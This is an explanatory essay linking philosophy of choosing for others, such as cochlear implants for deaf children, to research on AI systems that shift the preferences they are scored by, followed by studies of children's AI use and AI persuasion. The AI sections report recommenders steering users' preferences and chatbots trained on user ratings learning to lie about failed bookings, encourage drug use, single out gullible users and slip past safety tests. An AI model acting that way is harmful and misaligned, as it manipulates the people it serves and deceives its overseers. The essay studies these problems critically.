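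The clown case does not fit the rule exactly, as Howard acknowledges in a note, because the son would regret neither outcome. The separate check for adaptive preferences counts against the father, because the son would approve either way but only his approval of having been left uninjured is reliable. This removes one defence of breaking the boy's legs and does not prove that breaking them is wrong. But anyone who injures a child needs a very strong justification, and the father's only remaining one is his love of clowning.

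Stevie's parents can still choose wrongly, even if he would be glad either way. Harman's fourteen-year-old would also be glad either way, because she would love whichever child she had, yet waiting until her twenties is clearly better. Howard gives a similar example about regret. Milo, the bored boy in the children's novel *The Phantom Tollbooth*, longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. He can't use his regrets to decide whether to go, but school may still be good for him. Stevie's parents likewise have to decide on other grounds, such as his access to language, the risks of surgery and what the family can realistically provide.

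If a child would later be glad of either choice, his parents can't decide by asking which would make him gladder. Harman describes Mary, who is only just managing with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be passionately glad if she had the baby but only mildly glad if she didn't, because being prudent stirs less feeling than loving a child. Choosing by the strength of her later gladness would therefore lead her to the worse choice.

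The prediction that Stevie will be glad either way also assumes that things go reasonably well. It is much less reliable if his implant works badly or he grows up without full access to any language. Howard does not apply the rule to whether hearing parents should sign, but it might give an answer there. A child whose parents learn to sign will probably be glad they did, while one who reaches school age with poor speech and no sign language would have good reason to regret that they didn't.

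In 2009, Harman considered a rule much like Howard's and left open whether it is true. The rule would be false if a person could reasonably regret a choice that was both right and best for them, because the choice had given them a lasting aversion to it. Harman could not find a clear example, though years of tedious speech therapy might conceivably provide one.

### Choosing what you can't imagine

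L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about a related difficulty for people who choose for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Transformative Experience", Paul uses the term for an experience that teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes their core preferences, goals or way of life. Her standard example is becoming a parent.

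In the usual model of rational choice, you estimate how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for you. Paul argues that you can't do this for a transformative experience, because you don't know what it would be like and may afterwards judge it by different preferences from the ones you have now. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) points out that her conclusion depends on assuming what she sees as our culture's standard way of making decisions, so she is not claiming that such choices can never be rational.

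Asking people who have already had the experience may not help. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. You have talked to his followers, who think that of course you should accept. But they are vampires, and becoming vampires may have made them enthusiastic about it.

Harman thinks that testimony can often stand in for imagination. Suppose everyone who opens a mysterious box reports an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated. They also seem to lead more fulfilling lives afterwards, and they don't seem deluded. You could then rationally open the box without any idea of what the experience would be like. You could also rationally leave it shut if everyone had come away miserable.

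Paul responded to her critics in *Transformative Choice* (2015). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people who rely on others' verdicts are not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that to choose authentically they have to give it a value themselves. This objection is much weaker when parents choose for a baby, because the parents won't have the experience themselves. Howard argues that parents don't need to imagine life with an implant, as long as they can predict their child's attitude from what people in a similar position say.

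An early implant also may not be transformative in Paul's sense, because a baby has no life goals or settled preferences for it to replace. The term better fits an adult who hears for the first time than a child who has heard through an implant since infancy. Howard, however, calls an early implant a paradigm case, and the encyclopedia describes gaining a sense as one of the hardest experiences to imagine beforehand.

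Parents who rely on testimony have to ask whether the speaker's situation resembles their child's. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. Similarly, an adult with excellent speech, whose family could afford years of therapy, may be a poor guide for the parents of a child with an additional disability.

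Attachment can also distort testimony, and Harman recommends asking people why they are glad. If their main reason is that they would otherwise have been a different person, their gladness is weak evidence about which life is better. The evidence is much stronger when they can describe what they gained, what they missed and what the alternative might have offered. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of answer with a survey that covers only whether people are glad.

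In 2019, Richard Pettigrew proposed a way to include changing preferences in the calculation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People would weight the preferences they might come to have by how likely they are, then combine the preferences of their past, present and future selves, much as a group combines those of its members. Paul objected in 2022 that this treats our future selves like other people. A child is another person, so parents could use a version of the method without facing that objection. They would still need a common scale for comparing a contented Deaf life with a contented life with an implant, and research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are difficult, according to the encyclopedia.

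### Why people rarely regret what made them

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace has studied why people find it hard to regret choices on which their present lives depend. In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) distinguishes affirmation from "all-in regret". To affirm something in the past is to prefer, on balance, that it happened as it did, while to feel all-in regret is to prefer, on balance, that it had been different. Nobody can do both towards the same thing at once. Wallace argues that when we affirm the people and projects we love, we also commit ourselves to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist.

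A woman who had a child too young therefore can't regret the decision, because without it she would not have that child. But being unable to regret the decision doesn't make it a good one. Wallace says the same about a fictional version of the painter Gauguin, whom the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined leaving his family to paint in Tahiti. Wallace reads Williams as thinking that Gauguin's later success could justify his leaving, and replies that the success explains only why Gauguin can't regret leaving.

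Wallace's book applies this to deafness. In a passage quoted in Blumenthal-Barby's *The Impossibility of Regret*, he sees "no inconsistency whatsoever" in being glad of one's own disability while choosing that one's children should not have it. He suggests that some Deaf adults resist implants because they confuse gladness with justification. Blumenthal-Barby finds the distinction useful but doubts that the right choice is as clear for disability as it is for the young mother. That doubt is justified, because even if Deaf adults' gladness doesn't justify declining an implant, that is not a reason to choose one.

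Blumenthal-Barby also mentions that medical researchers measure regret about a decision with a standard questionnaire. If Wallace is right, a low regret score may partly reflect people's attachment to the lives that followed the decision.

Wallace's account is open to question. *Can We Intend the Past* describes him as claiming that loving someone involves something like a willingness to bring about whatever that person needed in order to exist, including past wrongs. Wallace accepts that, for all we know, this commits us to affirming atrocities without which the people we love would never have been born. The reviewer of *The View from Here* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* is surprised that Wallace does so little to defend such a controversial idea.

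Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, allows for more mixed attitudes. You can be glad you took an umbrella, given that it rained, without being glad that it rained. Gauguin can be glad on balance that he left and still wish he could have become the same painter without abandoning anyone. Similarly, a deaf adult may be very glad to have an implant, given that everyone at home spoke, without approving of their hearing parents' failure to learn to sign.

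If attachment makes regret difficult, then regret may be more informative than gladness when it does occur. Wallace doesn't go this far, but the inference matters for how parents interpret what implanted and Deaf adults tell them. People who have built their lives around their parents' choice have strong reasons to make peace with it, so if they still think it was wrong, attachment is unlikely to be why. The cause might be a faulty device or a miserable time in therapy, for example, and parents need to know which. They have reason to ask about reliability and repairs if an adult regrets an implant because it kept breaking down, or to book sign language lessons if the adult wishes their own parents had learned to sign.

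## How can an AI system come to shape the preferences it is judged by?

Parents choose an implant once and may wait twenty years to learn whether their child approves. A company that runs a chatbot or a video feed can measure its users' approval within seconds, adjust the system to get more of it, and do the same the next day. If using the system changes what people want, that change may account for some of the rise in approval.

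### How training on approval can reward influence

A recommender system picks the posts or videos a person sees. Its developers record what people click on, watch or share, and train the system to pick items that get more of these reactions. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

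Interest in training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is also growing. These ratings are free, suit companies that want satisfied customers, and could help tailor a chatbot to each person, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. A system can raise its score by giving people what they already want, or by changing them so that they want something it can supply more easily. Suppose someone likes documentaries about medieval music, but the platform has only a few. Its recommender could gain clicks by finding all of them, or by gradually getting the person interested in celebrity gossip, which the platform has plenty of. A count of clicks doesn't distinguish between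 these two methods.

An AI system can come to shape its users' preferences without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever adjustments raised the system's score, whether or not the developers know why they worked. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences through long use. The users then sincerely ask for what already suited the system's owner.

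Some AI systems are trained on a model of their users instead of on the users themselves. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) builds a simulated user from 636 million reactions by 2.5 million people on Chinese-language platforms. The simulated user predicts whether someone with a given history would like, share, save or dislike a new item. Another system can then be trained with those predictions as its reward.

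### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe an AI system acting over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the possible situations and actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward.

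One fixed reward function leaves no room for a person who changes their mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore introduced the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states, S, which describe the situation outside the person
- a set of cognitive states, Θ, covering anything inside the person that affects how they rate the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
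- a set of actions, A, that the AI can take
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state after an action
- a reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′), for each cognitive state θ.

Each reward function scores every possible step, including those that occur when the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober person can therefore have a view about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk, and can hold a different view once drunk.

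A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which version of the person's preferences to judge the system by.

To define influence in the model, Carroll and colleagues compare how the person's cognitive state is likely to develop under a policy with how it would develop if the AI did nothing. If the probabilities differ, the policy influences the person, even if the change is a side effect. The definition is sensible in theory, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a news feed, which has to put the stories in some order.

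Carroll and colleagues define preference change broadly. Someone who no longer wants breakfast because they have just eaten might count as having a new reward function, and so might someone who has learned a fact. They accept this because existing methods for learning people's preferences also fail to separate preferences from moods, mistakes and beliefs. They doubt that anyone could recover a person's one "true" reward function, if one exists.

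### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob has only two cognitive states. He starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. In his original state, Bob never wants to be shown this content, even if he later becomes a believer, while as a believer he always wants to be shown it, even if he later stops believing.

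| Who scores the step | AI shows conspiracy content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Believing Bob | +100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from an appendix, where Carroll and colleagues tell a different story with the same mathematical structure.

Suppose the AI acts for H steps, and Bob scores each step by the views he holds at the time. The first time it shows him a conspiracy theory, original Bob gives it −100. That makes him a believer, so he gives +100 for each of the remaining H − 1 steps. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). Doing nothing earns 10 points a step, or 10H in total.

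Over two steps, showing him the content earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps it earns 100 against 30, and the gap keeps growing. Converting Bob is therefore the best policy whenever the AI plans more than two steps ahead, as the paper says. (A table in its appendix lists converting him as best at any horizon, which doesn't fit these numbers.)

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks keep score in much the same way, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Other ways of scoring Bob give different answers. These are the totals over ten steps:

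| Whose views set the score | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment, starting as original Bob | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start, if he is original Bob | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start, if he is already a believer | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Scoring everything by Bob's final views makes converting him even more attractive. One step is enough, because he becomes a believer and awards +100 for the step that converted him. Using his later approval to defend the conversion is circular, as it is when Rawls's psychiatrist cites approval that the treatment produced. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a higher rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information.

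Scoring the AI by Bob's initial views protects original Bob, but it protects a believer's views just as firmly. If the AI first measures Bob's preferences when he is already a believer, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing for some other reason, the AI would push him back, even though he would now object. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Measuring his preferences again every month may not help, because a believer who has seen nothing but conspiracy theories will ask for more of them.

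They give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It then encourages those thoughts, even if he would later have questioned them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to whole populations. A system that keeps following people's past preferences matches their current ones less and less as they and their society change.

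### Can the numbers show whether influence is wrong?

Most readers will feel that the AI wrongs Bob by converting him. But the appendix has an example with the same structure, in which Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the AI to nudge her, even at times when she is tired.

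Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so any general rule that stops the AI from converting Bob also stops it from nudging Diana. Many people would want the two cases treated differently. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour may depend on something outside the mathematics, such as whether being energetic is a better state to judge from than being tired. A fuller description of each case might capture the difference, but someone would still have to decide what to include.

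The −100 penalty for converting original Bob may be too small if he hates the idea of spending years as a conspiracy theorist. He could set the penalty high enough to outweigh everything the believer might later award, but the believer could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores together also assumes that both use the same scale, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense even within one person's life.

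Adding up scores can even lead to a policy that every version of the person rejects. In another of the paper's examples, the person at first gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences them. After being influenced, they give 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for more influence. Both versions prefer to be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them for nine steps and doing nothing on the tenth earns 185, because the influenced person gives higher scores to both actions.

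### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules a designer might use and test them on Bob and several other invented people, including Derek, whose case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one.

| Rule: score each step by... | Does the AI convert original Bob? | Does it push Derek into poetry? |
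|---|---|---|
| the person's preferences at that moment | Yes | No |
| their final preferences | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| their initial preferences | No | Yes |
| the preferences they would have had without the AI | No | Yes |
| their preferences at that moment, but never alter how those preferences develop | No | No |
| their current preferences, looking only one step ahead | No | Yes |
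| the one set of preferences that the designer thinks is right | Depends on the designer's choice | Depends on the designer's choice |
| every set of preferences they could have, and act only if none of them objects | No | No |

Derek's case shows that an AI can change a person's later preferences even when its rule gives them no weight. Young Derek gives poetry a high score, so an AI that serves his initial preferences keeps pushing him towards it. The poet he becomes would score his life at −10 a step, but that score doesn't affect what the AI does. The same thing can happen if the designer has the AI serve ambitious Derek's preferences instead.

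Scoring an AI by the preferences a person would have had without it avoids lock-in, because it lets those preferences develop as they otherwise would. But it provides no way to recognise an improvement over that course of development. If someone would have stayed miserable without help, the AI would still be judged from that miserable point of view. This method also fails for Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the AI.

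A designer can forbid influence by allowing only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves the AI with nothing to do. The rule would also prohibit a good tutor or therapist, since people go to both in order to change.

The most original proposal is the last one in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD. It permits a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as the AI doing nothing ("unambiguous desirability"). It then rules out any permitted policy if another permitted policy would be better for one version of the person and no worse for the others ("Pareto efficiency").

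ParetoUD allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade them to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer their own job, but both would rather have either job than stay undecided, and so would the undecided Taylor. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI persuade Taylor to take up one of the jobs. But a single possible self can veto help that all the others want, even if that self is unreasonable. For Bob, Derek and Diana, some version of the person always objects, so the AI has to do nothing.

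Carroll and colleagues conclude that each rule either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Their examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. They also assume that the designer knows every preference a person could have and how the AI's actions would change it. No designer knows this, so the problem is harder in practice than in their analysis.

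More recent work tries to limit influence without banning it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers estimate how far a system moves someone's preferences compared with a chosen baseline system, then set a budget that caps both the size of each shift and the total over a set period. This would allow gradual learning and stop a feed from rapidly shortening someone's attention span. But the cap applies equally to changes people would welcome, and the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an existing feed that already shortens attention spans, a new feed that shortens them just as much would use none of its budget.

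### Does planning less far ahead help?

Converting Bob wasn't worthwhile over one or two steps, which suggests that stopping AI systems from planning far ahead could prevent this kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues find that doing so helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse.

A system that optimises over five steps can't learn a form of manipulation that takes ten. It also has less incentive to use any influence that lowers its reward at first and raises it later. One theorem covers cases where a person has two possible cognitive states, the change from one to the other is permanent, and each action has a predictable result. If the AI can get even slightly more reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon changes the person, because the extra reward eventually outweighs any initial loss.

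But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for the loss of trust, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. Unfortunately, a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait might also learn that getting people addicted increases its reward.

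An incentive to influence people can appear as a system's planning horizon lengthens, then disappear as it lengthens further. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, as its effect wears off. Influence therefore earns more in total only over horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested the system at 5 steps and again at 20 would miss this incentive.

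It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the person would keep watching in that session. That time depended on later recommendations too, even though the system seemed to make one choice at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. Real predictions are much less accurate, so nobody knows how close actual recommenders come to that policy.

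### A recommender that moves its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a trained recommender would learn to change users' preferences. They used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each simulated user chose items that fitted their current preferences, then shifted towards preferences better suited to the content they expected to see. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged.

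The team trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long term. They then scored the chosen items by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a feed of random items, which stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
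|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences towards one spot. The items it led them to choose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The recommender that looked one step ahead also shifted users' preferences, but less.

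Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender to do well on all three measures at once, so its good results on the two besides engagement are unsurprising. It scored much better by users' original preferences, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term version. They call this loss slight, but few companies would consider it so. The results show that a designer can restrain this kind of influence, but they don't show that users would have been better off.

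A company would not know its users perfectly, so the team also trained a model to predict how preferences change, using 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each, and tested it on another 2,500. The learned model ranked the recommenders in the right order but underestimated the harm. It estimated that the unpenalised long-term recommender would score 1.28 by users' initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. A company that relied on a check like this could wrongly conclude that users would still approve of its feed by their original standards.

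Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing people, and they say that not every real setting has this property. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can find such an opportunity when one exists, but not how common these opportunities are on real platforms.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. The 128,000 opening prompts fell into four groups:

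- In therapy conversations, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, and the user gave poor ratings if the chatbot admitted it.
- In advice conversations, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful and gave higher ratings afterwards if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
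- In political conversations, the user rewarded agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. The same thing happened with models from the Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

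The researchers then made 98% of the therapy users sensible. The other 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement and gave the rest appropriate advice. It could do this without an explicit statement that someone was gullible, because other differences between the groups also worked as cues.

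Safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the filtered chatbot stopped lying but tried to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected few problems in the trained models, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they detected no difference.

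When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate. But someone who checked the reasoning for bad motives might find only kind ones.

These results are good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to exploit the people who give them, but weaker evidence that it teaches a model to change what people want. The therapy and political conversations ended after a single reply, so the chatbot mostly learned to please users as they already were. The advice conversations come closest to preference shaping, because the chatbot changed what users did, which affected their later ratings. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, which would give users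 more time to change, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

### What newer work adds

Later research has studied newer models than the ones in these experiments, and other kinds of feedback. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. *Position* (2026) argues that this is a predictable result of rewarding affirmation, and notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. Those withdrawals are useful evidence because they involved products that people were using.

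*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes other ways the same problem can arise. In one study it cites, models trained to be warm agreed with more false statements in emotional conversations. In another, models learned through RLHF to mislead the people who evaluated them. Williams and colleagues' model could recognise vulnerable users and treat everyone else properly. In the article's own experiment, the model can't tell which type of user it is talking to, so it can't target anyone, and what it learns from users who reward validation may affect its answers to everyone.

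Much of this research still depends on simulated users, which cost little and avoid harming real people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work that finds training on them promising. But *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users in conversations with the same kinds of models and found that they behave differently. Real people flattered the models less than the models flattered them, and each side's flattery encouraged more from the other. Simulated users flattered the models more from their first reply onwards, and the models responded by becoming less flattering.

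This could distort results in either direction. Simulated users who are too eager to please may make manipulation look easier than it is, but a simulation in which the model backs off would miss a spiral in which a real person and a chatbot gradually talk each other into something. Williams and colleagues' conversations were too short for this to matter much. It would matter more in simulations of long relationships, where a person's preferences have time to change and the gap between simulated and real conversations may widen with every turn.

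## What is known about AI's effects on what people, especially the young, come to want?

In experiments, conversations with AI have changed political opinions, moral judgements and how much people want to keep talking to AI. Some of these changes faded within minutes or months, and researchers have not followed any of them for long. The participants were adults, although most children in the United States and Britain now use AI too.

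### How many children use AI, and for what?

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that researches and rates children's media, surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 86% had used AI and 24% used it every day. The 86% includes use of the AI summaries that search engines show automatically, but 67% of the children had used a chatbot, as had 58% of those aged 9 to 12.

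Among the children who used AI, 89% had used it for fun and 85% for schoolwork. Nearly half (49%) had asked it for advice about their future or goals, and 37% had discussed their feelings or problems with it. A quarter of the children who discussed their feelings sometimes thought AI understood them better than most people do.

Other surveys found less personal use. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Britain, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI and 11% have used it as someone to talk to or as a friend.

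The highest figures are for AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* reports that 72% of 1,060 American teenagers surveyed in spring 2025 had tried one, and over half used one at least a few times a month. These figures are probably too high. The head of research at Common Sense Media, which ran the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few months later, only 64% of the 1,458 teenagers in Pew's survey had used any AI chatbot, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*.

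For younger children, researchers have to rely on parents' reports. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) describes a survey of 1,578 parents of children aged eight or under, in which 29% said their child had used AI for school-related learning. The figure doesn't separate purpose-built AI tutors from ordinary chatbots.

AI toys are even harder to count. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that 49% of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight had bought an AI toy or were considering it, so the figure doesn't show how many had bought one. About a fifth liked the idea of the toy as a companion. A British poll in The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) found that half of children aged 16 and under had been given an AI toy or learning device, but it counted smart tablets. Common Sense Media's *AI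 in the Toy Box* (2026) warns that these toys have features that create emotional attachment, and recommends that no child of five or under use them. However, inspecting a toy's features can't show how attached children become.

### Beliefs

The best evidence on how long AI's influence lasts concerns political opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked British people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

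The researchers contacted 2,782 of these people again five to ten months later. AI had initially moved their opinions by 12.9 points more than the neutral chat, and 1.9 points of that remained. The human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had moved opinions by 7.3 points, and their remaining effect of 0.4 points was too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so the effect probably fades gradually.

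AI seems to have won because it said more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and when limited to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. These results show what AI can do when instructed to persuade, which is not how people normally use a chatbot.

A change of opinion is also a poor predictor of what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI made British adults 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not those that gained the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who had supported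 the cause beforehand, so the AI mostly got people to act on what they already wanted.

### Values

Values are broader than opinions about particular policies and normally change over years. They include how much weight someone gives to getting ahead compared with looking after other people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether an ordinary, helpful conversation with AI could shift people's values. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and filled in a standard values questionnaire. Before writing one piece of advice, three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a fourth read a fixed AI-written text.

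The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values, but all three chatbot groups still shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones, mainly by giving more weight to success and status. The shift was small to moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the fixed text. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

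A shift this brief could still affect a decision someone makes during the conversation, such as whether to take a job far from their partner, but it is not evidence that AI changes who people are.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more durable effect. The researchers asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to change their view of some of the acts. When it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed non-moral topics, so they may not have noticed its influence.

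The title claims more than the experiment can support. Participants judged the same few acts again, and their views on how severely to punish the people involved changed much less consistently. Another weakness is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people repeat a test. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the test would have been more convincing if the chatbot had sometimes pushed people towards the extremes. Only 47 people returned after two weeks, and only 26 had given any ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

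### Habits and attachment

The closest thing to a real-life test of preference shaping is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a chatbot's internal workings to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm, emotional and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

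At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to four points. Yet by the end of the month, users of the warmer versions were about six points more interested in future AI companionship. They had also felt sadder when each week's conversations ended. Research on addiction has also found that people can want something more while liking it less.

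A company that took this demand as proof of its chatbot's quality would be relying on a desire the chatbot had helped create. A single conversation had no such effect a month later, so repetition seems to matter. The warmer versions did not improve or worsen people's emotional health or social lives over the month.

Attachment grew while enjoyment fell for 23% of participants. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a sign of dependency, but it also occurred with the colder versions. They estimate that the warmer versions caused one extra case for every 23 people, so most of these cases would probably have occurred anyway.

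Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to use it for company a year later. Among the 331 still using it, the number who described it at least partly as a companion rose from 173 to 217.

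Heavier users at follow-up also tended to spend less time with other people and to have lower well-being. These links were weak, and the researchers measured all three at the same time, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced time with other people or having less company led people to use it more. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and they may have been the users who had lost interest or those who were doing worst.

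### Chatbots that agree too much

Training on users' ratings can reward a chatbot for flattery, and experiments have measured how that flattery affects people. In the final experiment of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering version were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right, than those who talked to the critical one. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

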